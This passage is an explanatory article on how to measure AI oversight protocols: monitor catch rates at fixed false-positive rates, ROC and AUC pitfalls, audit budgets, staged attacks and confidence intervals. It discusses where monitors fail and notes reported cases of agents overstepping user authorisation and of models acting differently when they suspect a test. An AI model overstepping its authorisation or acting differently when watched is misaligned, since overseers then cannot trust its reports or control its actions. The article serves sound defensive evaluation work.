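# Metrics for AI oversight: safety, usefulness and audit budgets

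## What an oversight protocol is and what is measured about it

An oversight protocol is a set of rules for checking what an AI system does. It specifies which actions are checked, who or what checks them, and what happens when something looks wrong. Developers need such rules because of AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop, issuing commands and reading the results until a task is finished. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), the AI developer Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. No staff can read that much output, so developers run an automated check before the human one. Measuring a protocol means finding out how much harm it would stop, how much human time it takes, and how much good work it delays or loses.

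### The parts of a protocol

Suppose a firm gives an AI agent 10,000 tasks a day and has enough staff to review 200 of them. A run is everything the agent does on one task, from the first message to the last action, so the staff can review 2% of each day's runs.

A monitor reads all 10,000 runs and gives each one a suspicion score. It is an automated system, usually another language model. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by three choices: how much of the run it sees, when it gives a score, and how it arrives at the score. Most of the paper's monitors use a scale from 1 to 10. What a monitor sees can matter a good deal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor on the company's coding agent. This monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because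 the designers were concerned that the explanations might lead it to a bad decision. When they put the explanations and the results of the commands back in, the monitor did worse on their test set of dangerous actions.

A score has no effect until the firm picks a threshold and flags every run that scores at or above it. Suppose that on an ordinary day a threshold of 7 produces 200 flags and a threshold of 5 produces 900. The lower threshold would catch more harmful runs, but the staff could not read most of the runs it flagged, so the firm settles on 7. The firm has based the threshold on how many runs its staff can review, and Pramod and colleagues treat the threshold the same way.

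Protocols differ in what happens after a monitor raises a flag. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies monitor their own internal agents: monitors read transcripts after the agent has acted, and human reviewers judge the suspicious ones and decide how to respond. Anthropic's auto mode checks commands before they run. It refuses a flagged command and tells the agent to look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and hands over to the user. An agent that is checked only afterwards can keep acting in the meantime. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, and that Pistillo and colleagues retell, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reading three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

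At the imaginary firm a person reviews every flag, which is unusual today. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's monitors raise roughly 100,000 flags a week. After automated filtering and AI-written summaries, people review about 50 of these, so few flags lead to a human decision. By the same estimate, people review at most one transcript in a million on the company's most-used internal platform.

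The remaining part, the red team, exists only for the test. It consists of people or models that play the adversary and produce the harmful behaviour the protocol is meant to stop.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose the firm's red team stages 100 harmful runs. For comparison the firm takes the 10,000 runs of one ordinary day and assumes that they are all harmless. It puts both sets through the same monitor at the same threshold, and every run lands in one of four cells:

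| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 80 (caught) | 20 (missed) | 100 |
| **Harmless** | 200 (false alarms) | 9,800 (rightly let through) | 10,000 |

Two rates come straight from the table:

- Catch rate = caught ÷ all harmful = 80 ÷ 100 = 80%
- False-positive rate = false alarms ÷ all harmless = 200 ÷ 10,000 = 2%

The catch rate is also called the true-positive rate, recall or, in medicine, sensitivity. Some authors report the miss rate, or false-negative rate, which is one minus the catch rate (20% here). The catch rate and false-positive rate at one threshold together make up an operating point.

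Each rate uses only one row, so it does not depend on the base rate, the share of all runs that are harmful. If the red team staged 500 harmful runs instead of 100 and the monitor flagged 400 of them, the catch rate would still be 80%. The share of flags that are correct does depend on the base rate, because it uses both rows.

Anthropic's figures for auto mode show a real table of this kind. The harmless row holds 10,000 actual commands from employees' sessions. The harmful row comes in two versions: 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped what the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go. The monitor has a quick first stage, which on its own flags 8.5% of the harmless commands and misses 6.6% of the real harmful ones. A slower second stage looks again at whatever the first stage flagged. With both stages running, false positives fall to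 0.4% and misses rise to 17%. If those rates carried over to the imaginary firm, the first stage alone would bring its staff 850 false alarms a day, more than four times what they can read, and the full monitor would bring them 40. (Anthropic was scoring single commands and the firm scores whole runs, so this is only an illustration.)

The same two-stage monitor misses 5.7% of the synthetic attempts, so a catch rate depends on the set of attacks as well as the monitor. Anthropic treats the 17% figure as the more realistic one. It is also less certain, because with 52 cases each additional miss moves the rate by about two percentage points.

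### Why one number cannot score a protocol

Any score built from only one row of the table ranks highest either a protocol that blocks everything or one that approves everything. Blocking everything gives a catch rate of 100%, and no red team can beat it, but the firm gets none of its 10,000 tasks done. The protocol that approves everything stops no attacks, though it has a false-positive rate of zero and leaves all of the agent's work intact.

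Averaging safety and usefulness can give very different protocols the same score. If each measure runs from 0 to 100%, both of these protocols average 50%. So does a protocol that blocks half of all runs at random, stopping about half the attacks and half the honest work.

Tests for AI agents have the same problem. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) reports that an agent that takes no action gets a perfect safety score but is almost entirely unhelpful. It describes the usual remedy as pairing each harmful request with a benign counterpart, as the benchmarks AgentHarm and SafeArena do, so that an agent cannot be rated safe just by refusing everything.

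Some human oversight comes close to approving everything. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of poor oversight. Anthropic therefore had an outside vendor run a staged test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. The testers refused it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

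This is a company's test of its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. The comparison also covers only harmful cases. It gives no false-positive rate for the testers or for auto mode on the same sessions, so the 89% is not yet an operating point. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a protocol is safe because a person approves each step.

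The baseline for any catch rate is what the firm would get without a monitor. If its staff reviewed 200 runs picked at random, they would on average see 2% of the harmful runs and 2% of the harmless ones. The 80% catch rate in the table is useful because the monitor still flags only 2% of the harmless runs.

### Safety on harmful attempts, usefulness on honest work

In these evaluations safety means the probability that harm is prevented *given that* the AI, or someone using it, attempts it. The condition does a lot of work. Suppose the agent attempts something harmful once a day and the firm approves everything. Then 9,999 of 10,000 runs end without harm, and a safety score taken over all runs would be 99.99%. The agent's good behaviour earned that score, and the protocol contributed nothing. Written out, for a single run:

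P(harm) = P(attempt) × (1 − safety)

A test of the protocol estimates only the second factor. Nobody can state the first with much confidence, because it changes with every new model, and Pistillo and colleagues stress that developers cannot guarantee that their agents are aligned, meaning that the agents pursue the intended goals. Keeping the factors separate lets the firm ask how well its protocol would work if the agent were worse than expected.

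Evaluators measure usefulness on honest work. If harmful runs counted, a protocol would score lower each time it stopped an attack, because the attacker's task would go unfinished. Definitions of usefulness vary. *Sapien* (2026), for example, tests a system of rules governing what an agent's tools may do. It defines utility as the fraction of tasks the agent completes in a benign environment, and security as whether attackers can reach their goals with the rules in force. On one benchmark, with 97 tasks and 949 attacks, the agent under these rules completed about as many tasks as an agent with no rules.

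Once the two rows have separate scores, the evaluator can hold one fixed and push the other as far as it will go. Leaving aside the question of when in a run the flag arrives, the problem that Pramod and colleagues set their monitors is:

maximise P(flag | harmful) subject to P(flag | harmless) ≤ α

The vertical bar means "given that the run is", and α is the highest false-positive rate the reviewers can handle. Pramod and colleagues use 10%, but the imaginary firm has to use 2% because it has only 200 reviews. Pramod and colleagues take the fixed review budget from AI control research, which studies oversight for models that may be working against their overseers. In 2023 and 2024, that research popularised scoring safety and usefulness under such a budget.

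### Why the attempts have to be staged

Ordinary traffic supplies thousands of cases a day for the harmless row, but the harmful row is hard to fill. Anthropic says its set has only 52 cases because each one requires the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone then has to capture and label it. The set is also biased, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone or something flagged later, and so omits any dangerous action that went unnoticed. GovAI raises a similar objection to OpenAI's finding that its monitor flagged every transcript employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

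*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a firm's own traffic by having people judge flagged cases to estimate false alarms and sample unflagged cases to estimate misses. The first method works well, and the firm's reviewers already do it every day as part of their job. The second requires many reviews when misses are rare. If the monitor lets through 9,800 runs a day and one of them is harmful, a random sample of 200 has about a 2% chance of including it. The firm would need its entire review capacity for about seven weeks, on average, to find a single miss, and it would have to find dozens to estimate a rate.

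Staging avoids this problem because the tester already knows the right answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about human overseers and recommends adding known-bad outputs to the approval queue to see whether people catch them. Older industries run similar tests. Pistillo and colleagues mention that the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the regulator knows. They want AI companies to plant flaws across all agent activity and count how many get past both monitors and people. They found no published test of this kind for the human reviewers who come after the monitors. GovAI asks companies to report how many staged attacks reach human review, since a later filter can discard a transcript that the monitor flagged,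 and how many of those the reviewers escalate.

Staged attacks may not look like real ones. When Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs, auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo had built the attacks to find the monitor's weak points. Staged tests can also overstate detection. Pistillo and colleagues expect this of planted flaws, because both people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

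Evaluators test a protocol on staged attacks and honest work, and report four measures. The catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of attacks the monitor flags when its rate of false alarms is held at a set level. The firm's monitor catches 80% of attacks while flagging 2% of harmless runs. The human audit budget is the amount of human review this requires, which is 200 runs a day for the firm. Usefulness is the share of the agent's value on honest tasks that remains under the protocol, and evaluators often plot it against safety as a curve. Win probability is the chance that the firm beats an opposing red team in a defined contest.

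## Catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate

At a threshold of 7, the firm's monitor catches 80% of attacks with a 2% false-positive rate. Two evaluators who chose different thresholds could correctly report different catch rates for the same monitor. Fixing the false-positive rate makes their results comparable.

### Building the curve

Suppose the firm keeps every suspicion score from its test of 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless runs. It can then try each threshold without running the monitor again. It starts by flagging only the runs with the top score and lowers the threshold one step at a time:

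| Threshold | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Catch rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 58 | 60 | 58% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 70 | 110 | 70% | 1.1% |
| 7 | 80 | 200 | 80% | 2% |
| 6 | 86 | 450 | 86% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 91 | 900 | 91% | 9% |
| 4 | 95 | 1,900 | 95% | 19% |
| 3 | 98 | 3,800 | 98% | 38% |
| 2 | 99 | 6,500 | 99% | 65% |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

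Each row is one operating point. The points form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve when plotted with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the catch rate on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the monitor flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Random scores would give the diagonal between those corners. A good monitor's curve climbs steeply near the left edge.

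The table shows the catch rate at 2% false positives, but no threshold gives exactly 1%. An evaluator who stays under the 1% limit uses the threshold of 9 and reports 58%, while one who draws a straight line between the neighbouring points reports 68%. The firm could achieve the 68% by flagging every run that scores 9 or 10 and a random four-fifths of those that score 8. Both conventions are defensible, but a ten-point gap between two papers could come from this choice alone.

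### Why the area under the curve can mislead

The usual summary of an ROC curve is the area under it (AUC or AUROC). The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1 and a random one has 0.5. The firm's monitor has an AUC of 0.963.

Only about 1.3% of that area comes from false-positive rates of 2% or less, the range the firm can use. Suppose a rival monitor catches 55% of attacks at 2% false positives and 99.5% at 10%, and its ROC curve is a straight line between those points and out to the corners. Its AUC is 0.965, slightly better than that of the firm's monitor. But at 2% false positives, the rival misses 45% of attacks, while the firm's monitor misses 20%.

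Real monitors can also have a high AUC but a modest catch rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tests monitors that use an agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Its combined monitor, which also uses the agent's observable behaviour, had an AUC of 0.957 on one test set. It caught 64% of the harmful cases at a threshold certified to keep false positives within 5%, and 74% at one certified for 10%. On a second test set, where its AUC was 0.935, it caught 72% and 78%. The researchers had decided beforehand that a usable monitor must catch at least 80% at both limits, so the combined monitor failed on both sets, although it did better than monitors without the activations.

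Even a 5% false-positive rate is high for many uses. *PromptShield* (2025) examines a popular detector of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. At one setting, the detector caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless inputs, a false-positive rate the paper considers too high for practical use. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports catch rates at a 1% false-positive rate, because a system that screens every tool output handles far more harmless outputs than attacks.

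One remedy is to measure the area only over the range that matters. The partial area up to a limit α is

pAUC(α) = area under the ROC curve between false-positive rates of 0 and α

Dividing the partial area by α gives the average catch rate over that range. With α at 2%, the firm's monitor averages 62% and the rival averages 28%, which ranks them correctly. The partial area still averages over thresholds the firm won't use, and when two curves cross, a small change in α can change which monitor scores higher. If the firm already knows its limit, the catch rate at that limit is simpler and more useful.

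Another remedy is a detection error tradeoff (DET) plot, which shows the miss rate against the false-positive rate and stretches both axes so that small values spread out. On an ordinary ROC plot, false-positive rates from 0.1% to 1% take up less than a hundredth of the width. On the usual DET axes, which are based on the normal distribution, they take up more than half as much width as rates from 10% to 50%. If the scores of harmful and harmless runs both follow normal distributions, the DET curve is a straight line, so two monitors are easy to compare by eye.

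### Precision and F1 change when attacks become rare

Many papers on detectors report precision, the share of flags that are correct, or F1, which combines precision with the catch rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate)

Both numbers depend on the base rate. If π is the share of runs that are harmful, c the catch rate and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πc ÷ (πc + (1 − π)f)

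Take a monitor that catches 90% of attacks at 2% false positives, and change nothing except how common attacks are:

| Share of runs that are harmful | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97.8% | 93.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 83.3% | 86.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 31.3% | 46.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

On a benchmark that is half attacks, this monitor would have an F1 of about 94%. At the firm, if one run in 10,000 is harmful, its F1 would be about 0.9%, even though its catch rate and false-positive rate are the same in both places. Pramod and colleagues leave F1 out of their benchmark because attacks make up a far larger share of a test set than of real traffic, so F1 on the test set is a poor guide to performance in use.

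Published detectors lose precision just as steeply as attacks become rarer. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests one that almost perfectly ranks prompt injections above harmless inputs. If there were nine harmless inputs for each attack, 89% of its flags would be correct, but only 7% would be if there were 999. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.879 and a threshold set to catch 80% of attacks. When 2% of runs are attacks, it raises about 12 false alerts for every true one. That ratio implies a false-positive rate of about 20%, which can't be worked out from the AUC alone.

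A monitor with low precision may still be worth using. If the firm's staff can read 200 flags a day, and one of those is usually the day's only attack, a precision of 0.5% may be a good result. Precision is worth reporting because it describes the reviewers' workload and how often they will find something, but it has to be reported with the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends giving precision over a plausible range of base rates, because few organisations know the true one. In its worked example, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% when one interaction in 100 is an attack. If attacks become ten times rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall tenfold, to 0.1%, to keep precision about the same.

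An evaluator estimating precision at a low base rate should use the formula on the full test set rather than discard attacks to match that rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports that, for one detector at a 2% base rate, discarding attacks gave an uncertainty interval 2.46 times as wide as weighting the full set did.

The formula cannot correct for a change in the kind of harmless work. The same paper finds that precision depends as much on the mix of harmless items as on how rare attacks are. For example, if a monitor flags almost no routine spreadsheet tasks but a tenth of security audits, its false-positive rate will rise when the firm takes on more audits. Catch rate and false-positive rate therefore carry over to a new base rate only if the harmful and harmless runs stay similar.

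### The misuse monitoring benchmark

Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark to test many monitors on the same cases at the same false-positive limit. It has about 6,200 agent transcripts and covers two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, a harmful instruction arrives in something the agent reads, such as an email.

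The decomposition cases start from 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences of user requests in an existing dataset. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, wrote the agent's replies and invented the results of the agent's tool calls. The researchers built a harder version of each harmful sequence by inserting unrelated harmless requests. For the injection cases, they took 947 combinations of a user task and an injected task from recorded AgentDojo runs, cut each run off where the malicious text reached the agent, and had Gemma write up to three continuations. In two of them, the agent obeys the injected instruction. In the third, which counts as harmless, it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task. A separate check used 1,644 more transcripts, which end with the agent refusing a harmful request.

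They ran 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen prompt an ordinary language model, and differ in their instructions and in how much of the conversation the model sees. The other three use "guard models", which are trained specifically to classify content as safe or unsafe. The table gives results for five of the prompted monitors, all on Gemma 4. Each catch rate is the highest that monitor reached with a false-positive rate at or below 10%.

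| What the monitor sees and judges | Decomposition: AUC | Decomposition: catch rate | Injection: AUC | Injection: catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.904 | 78.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% |
| The whole conversation; the intent behind the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 0.521 | No usable threshold |
| The whole conversation; the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% |
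| Suspicious quotations picked out by another model call | 0.953 | 93.2% | 0.990 | 99.5% |
| User messages and tool results, without the agent's replies | 0.945 | 94.4% | 0.511 | No usable threshold |

Asking the monitor about the agent's action instead of the intent behind the tasks barely reduced performance on decomposition attacks and raised the AUC on injection from 0.52 to 0.985. The monitors that judged intent failed on injection because they reacted to the malicious instruction, which appears in every injection transcript, including the harmless ones where the agent ignores it. A test set whose harmless half contained no malicious text would have hidden this weakness. The guard models had a similar problem. Llama Guard 4, with its standard list of harm categories, caught 83% of attacks in the main decomposition set but only 49% of injections.

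Gemma 4 both wrote the transcripts and ran the monitors in the table, so the monitors could have recognised its style. The researchers therefore repeated three of the configurations on other models. The intent-judging monitor did badly on injections with all nine models that ran it, which suggests that Gemma's double role did not cause the result. The reruns cannot rule out that Gemma's transcripts contain clues any monitor could detect.

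The reruns also show that choosing a monitor by AUC can mean picking the one that catches fewer attacks at a given false-positive rate. On the main decomposition set, the monitor that sees only the current message had an AUC of 0.877 when it ran on Mistral Small 3.2 and 0.863 on the much smaller Qwen3.5 2B. At a 10% false-positive rate, the Mistral version caught 35% of attacks and the Qwen version caught 69%.

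Two details matter when comparing these figures with another paper's. For decomposition attacks, the catch rate excludes 105 of the 1,164 harmful transcripts because they turned out to contain no concretely harmful action, but the AUC includes them. The 10% limit is also loose, since it would mean 1,000 false alarms a day at the imaginary firm. Most of the monitors had a usable threshold at that limit. Pramod and colleagues warn against treating high AUCs as evidence that the monitors are ready for real traffic, and they say the results do not measure robustness against a deliberate adversary. The benchmark also scores when the first flag arrives, which the catch rates here do not reflect.

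### Coarse scores

On the injection cases, the two monitors without a usable threshold had a problem that an AUC does not show. The monitor that judged intent gave 63% of harmless transcripts the maximum score of 10, and the monitor that saw only user messages and tool results gave 86% of them that score. Even the strictest possible threshold, 10, therefore flagged 63% of harmless runs for the first monitor and 86% for the second. Pramod and colleagues call this minimum false-positive rate a saturation floor.

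Breaking ties at random would not help much. To reach a 2% false-positive rate, the firm could flag only 2 in every 63 top-scoring runs, chosen at random. Even if every attack had the top score, the firm would catch only about 3% of them, barely better than picking runs at random without a monitor.

A monitor can also separate the two groups well and still have no threshold near the limit. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, gave whole-number scores in this test. On decomposition attacks its two monitors had AUCs of about 0.945. A threshold of 9 gave false-positive rates of about 14%, over the 10% limit, and a threshold of 10 gave no false positives at all. The evaluation had to use 10, where both monitors caught 55% of attacks. Other models with similar AUCs caught more than 90%. Most of this gap may come from the scale, since a score of 9.5 might have allowed a much better operating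 point. (Haiku also ran on only a quarter of the cases.)

Averaging several scores for the same run makes the scale finer. Pramod and colleagues asked their locally run models for five scores each time and took the mean, which gives steps of 0.2 instead of 1 for their three core monitors. These steps were fine enough for most of the monitors at a 10% false-positive limit. At 2%, the level the imaginary firm needs, five of six results for the core monitors on Gemma had no usable threshold. The firm couldn't learn this from a paper that reports only an AUC or only a catch rate at 10%.

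Counting the distinct scores a monitor produces is a simple way to check for this kind of problem. In one trial run, Qwen3.6 used up its allowed output on preliminary reasoning and never gave a score, so the software recorded the lowest score by default. The AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500, and the number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10. The count needs no labels, so a firm could also track it on live traffic.

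### OpenAI's product of two rates

OpenAI uses a different summary to measure how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, in particular from its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, call the metric g-mean²:

g-mean² = catch rate × (1 − false-positive rate)

The second factor is the true-negative rate, or specificity, which is the share of harmless items that the monitor correctly lets through. The researchers wanted to compare models that differ in how often they show the behaviour in question. F1 would have confused changes in that frequency with changes in how easy the behaviour is to detect. In their examples, a monitor that flags everything can have a high F1 if most of the test items are positive, but its g-mean² is zero. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of positive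 items and 99% of negative items has a g-mean² of 0.98 whatever the base rate, while its F1 drops as the behaviour becomes rarer. Other papers also use the metric, including *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which tracks it during a model's training.

The product weights the two kinds of error equally. A monitor that catches 90% of attacks at a 10% false-positive rate scores 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, and one that catches 82% at a 1% rate scores 0.82 × 0.99 ≈ 0.81. On the firm's 10,000 daily runs, the first monitor raises 1,000 false alarms and the second raises 100. The firm could use only the second, even though their scores are the same.

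Guan and colleagues say that their monitors usually have true-negative rates close to 1, so in practice the metric mostly follows the catch rate. That holds for comparisons among monitors with few false alarms, but rates close to 1 can still differ in ways that matter to a firm. At the same catch rate, a monitor with a true-negative rate of 98% raises twenty times as many false alarms as one with 99.9%, but the product of its two rates is only about 2% lower. The paper gives 0.25 as the score of a random monitor, which is right for one that flags half of everything, but one that flags a random 2% scores only about 0.02. The metric suits its original purpose of following one property across many models, but readers who want to choose a monitor need the two rates separately.

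### How many cases a test needs

Catch rates and false-positive rates are estimates from samples, and the two rows of the table usually have very different sample sizes. A monitor that raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless items could still have a true false-positive rate above zero. If the true rate were f, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be (1 − f) to the power of 3,000. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 0.1%, so the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. When there are no false alarms, dividing 3 by the number of items gives approximately the same limit. With only 100 harmless items, the limit is 3%, which is more than the imaginary firm can tolerate.

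The harmful row has fewer cases, so its rate is less certain. If a monitor catches 40 of 50 attacks, the observed rate is 80% and the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%. This is the Wilson interval, a standard choice that works well for small samples and rates near 0 or 100%. The firm's 80 out of 100 gives an interval of about 71% to 87%. Anthropic's miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases, which corresponds to nine misses, has an interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Its 0.4% false-positive rate comes from 10,000 commands, so the interval is much narrower, at about 0.3% to 0.5%.

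For most tests, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out results with fewer than three positive cases. That is a low minimum. A monitor that catches three out of three has a perfect catch rate, but its Wilson interval reaches down to 44%.

An interval for a catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate also has to allow for error in the threshold, because a different sample of harmless runs could have changed the threshold and, with it, the catch rate. To account for this with the bootstrap, the evaluator draws a new test set of the same size from the original one, with repeats allowed, chooses the threshold again, and records the catch rate. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Pramod and colleagues did this 2,000 times. Their simplest monitor caught 78% of decomposition attacks, but at a threshold that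 only just met the 10% false-positive limit. In 12% of the rounds no threshold met the limit, and they counted the catch rate in those rounds as zero, so the lower end of the interval is zero.

The same method works for comparing two monitors, and it works best when both are tested on the same requests. Resampling the requests and comparing both monitors on each new sample removes the variation that comes from some requests being harder for both. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, adding internal activations raised the catch rate at the 5% limit by 8.3 points (interval 4.9 to 11.7) on requests unlike those used to build the monitor. At the 10% limit, the gain was 3.4 points (0.5 to 6.2).

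These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Three thousand commands from thirty coding sessions contain less information than three thousand commands from separate sessions, because a monitor's mistake about one session may make it flag many commands in that session. Evaluators can allow for this by resampling whole sessions. However, the intervals don't account for unrepresentative test cases. If the staged attacks are easier to catch than real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high, and adding more of them will narrow the interval without correcting the error.

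### Setting the threshold on held-out data

If the firm chose its threshold using the same harmless runs it uses to measure the false-positive rate, the measured rate would be slightly too low, because the threshold would fit chance variation in that sample. Suppose the firm set the threshold just above the highest score among 100 harmless runs. The measured false-positive rate would be zero, but a new harmless run would have a 1 in 101 chance of scoring higher than all 100 (assuming no ties), so the firm should expect about 100 false alarms in a day of 10,000 runs.

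If a threshold leaves k of n harmless runs above it, the expected false-positive rate on new runs is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1). This is very close to k ÷ n with thousands of runs, but the difference is large with a few hundred runs and a strict limit. *Passing the Test You Trained On* sets its 1% threshold on the same harmless items it uses for evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. Its test sets that include attacks contain 585 to 1,533 harmless items, so a 1% limit allows 5 to 15 false alarms, and one or two unusual items can move the threshold.

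The remedy is to set the threshold on one group of harmless runs and measure both rates on others. Pramod and colleagues report their main results without this step, but they also tested it. For the decomposition cases, they set aside 58 harmless transcripts, chose a threshold for each monitor that was meant to flag 10% of them, and applied it to the remaining 525. False-positive rates ranged from 1.3% to 13% across monitors. The monitor at 1.3% caught 54% of attacks, compared with 86% when the researchers picked the threshold afterwards. With only 58 transcripts for setting the threshold, chance alone would typically move the false-positive rate by about four percentage points, and tied scores add to the error.

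When the researchers repeated the split 500 times, the average catch rate hardly differed from the main results. Their published catch rates are therefore a fair description of the monitors' average performance. But a firm uses only one threshold at a time, and that threshold may come from an unlucky split.

A firm can also set the threshold conservatively, so that the limit is likely to hold on new data, but this lowers the catch rate. With thresholds certified for a 5% limit, the combined monitor in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had an actual false-positive rate of only 2.1% on unfamiliar requests. Without the safety margin, a monitor aimed at a 10% false-positive rate caught 81% of attacks, which would have met the researchers' 80% target, but its actual false-positive rate was 11.4%. A catch rate reported "at 10%" may come from either kind of threshold, so papers should also give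 the actual false-positive rate.

A similar problem arises whenever someone selects cases and measures them on the same data. In some of OpenAI's tests, researchers give a model a hint, see whether its behaviour changes, and check whether a monitor can tell. The original method kept every problem where the hint seemed to have an effect, including many where the difference was due to chance. Guan and colleagues found that this had made monitoring appear to get worse late in one model's training, when in fact the behaviour had mostly disappeared and there was little left to detect. They now use 60% of the samples to select the problems and the other 40% to compute the score.

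Unlike a benchmark, the imaginary firm gets 10,000 new runs every day, nearly all of them harmless, so it can set the threshold on one day's traffic and check it on the next. If the number of flags jumps, the work or the monitor has changed, and the firm needs to reset the threshold and measure the catch rate again.

### Extrapolating to lower false-positive rates

Sometimes a firm needs a catch rate at a false-positive rate too low to measure with the data it has. Redwood Research, an organisation that works on AI control, has found that a monitor's ROC curve is often a straight line when both axes use the logit, which turns a probability p into

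logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The logit stretches out rates near 0 and 100%, much as a DET plot does. On these axes a straight line means

logit(catch rate) = a + b × logit(false-positive rate)

The line is exactly straight if the scores of harmful runs and of harmless runs each follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal, because moving the threshold then changes both logits at a constant rate. The slope b depends on how widely the scores spread within each group, and a depends on how far apart the two groups are. Real scores may not follow this pattern, so the straight line is an empirical observation that has to be checked for each monitor.

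Two measured points are enough to draw the line. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of attacks at 10% false positives and 60% at 1%:

- The logits of the catch rates are 2.20 and 0.41, and those of the false-positive rates are −2.20 and −4.60.
- The slope is therefore (2.20 − 0.41) ÷ (4.60 − 2.20), or about 0.75.
- A false-positive rate of 0.1% has a logit of −6.91, which is 2.31 below the logit of 1%. The catch rate's logit falls by 0.75 × 2.31, from 0.41 to about −1.32.
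- Turned back into a probability, that is about 21%.

The catch rate falls from 90% to 60% with the first tenfold cut in false alarms, and to 21% with the next. Someone who judged the monitor by its catch rate at the loose limit would greatly overestimate how well it performs at the strict one.

The extrapolation magnifies sampling error. If the 60% came from 30 catches in 50 attacks, its 95% interval runs from 46% to 72%. With the other point held fixed, the predicted catch rate at 0.1% could be from about 8% to 44%. More measured points would narrow this range and show whether the line is straight in the part of the curve the data cover.

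The line is unreliable in several situations. The clearest is when scores are coarse. If a monitor gives its top score to 63% of harmless runs, no threshold produces a false-positive rate below 63%, so there is no lower rate to extrapolate to. A mix of attacks can also bend the curve. If a monitor easily catches half of the attacks and cannot detect the rest, its catch rate may stay near 50% over a wide range of false-positive rates and then drop sharply.

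Mislabelled runs distort the catch rate when the false-positive limit is very low. The firm assumed that all 10,000 of its ordinary runs were harmless. If five were in fact harmful and the monitor gave them top scores, the measured false-positive rate could not go below 0.05% unless the threshold was high enough to miss those five attacks. Before relying on a catch rate at such a strict limit, the firm should have people read the highest-scoring "harmless" runs, which at 0.05% means reading only five.

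## What counts as a catch and what counts as a false alarm

The imaginary firm counts runs, but many monitors score an agent's messages or actions one at a time, so an evaluator has to decide how to combine those scores into a catch or a false alarm. The same monitor can have very different catch and false alarm rates depending on that decision.

### Messages, actions, runs and deployments

Suppose a monitor checks every action and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, and each run has 50 actions. If the errors are independent, a harmless run escapes without a flag with probability 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. The monitor therefore flags about 39% of harmless runs, which at the firm is almost 4,000 a day. In general,

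run-level false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

where f is the false-positive rate per action and n is the number of actions in a run. To flag only 1% of harmless runs, the monitor needs a rate of about 0.02% per action. For the firm's limit of 2% of runs, it needs about 0.04%.

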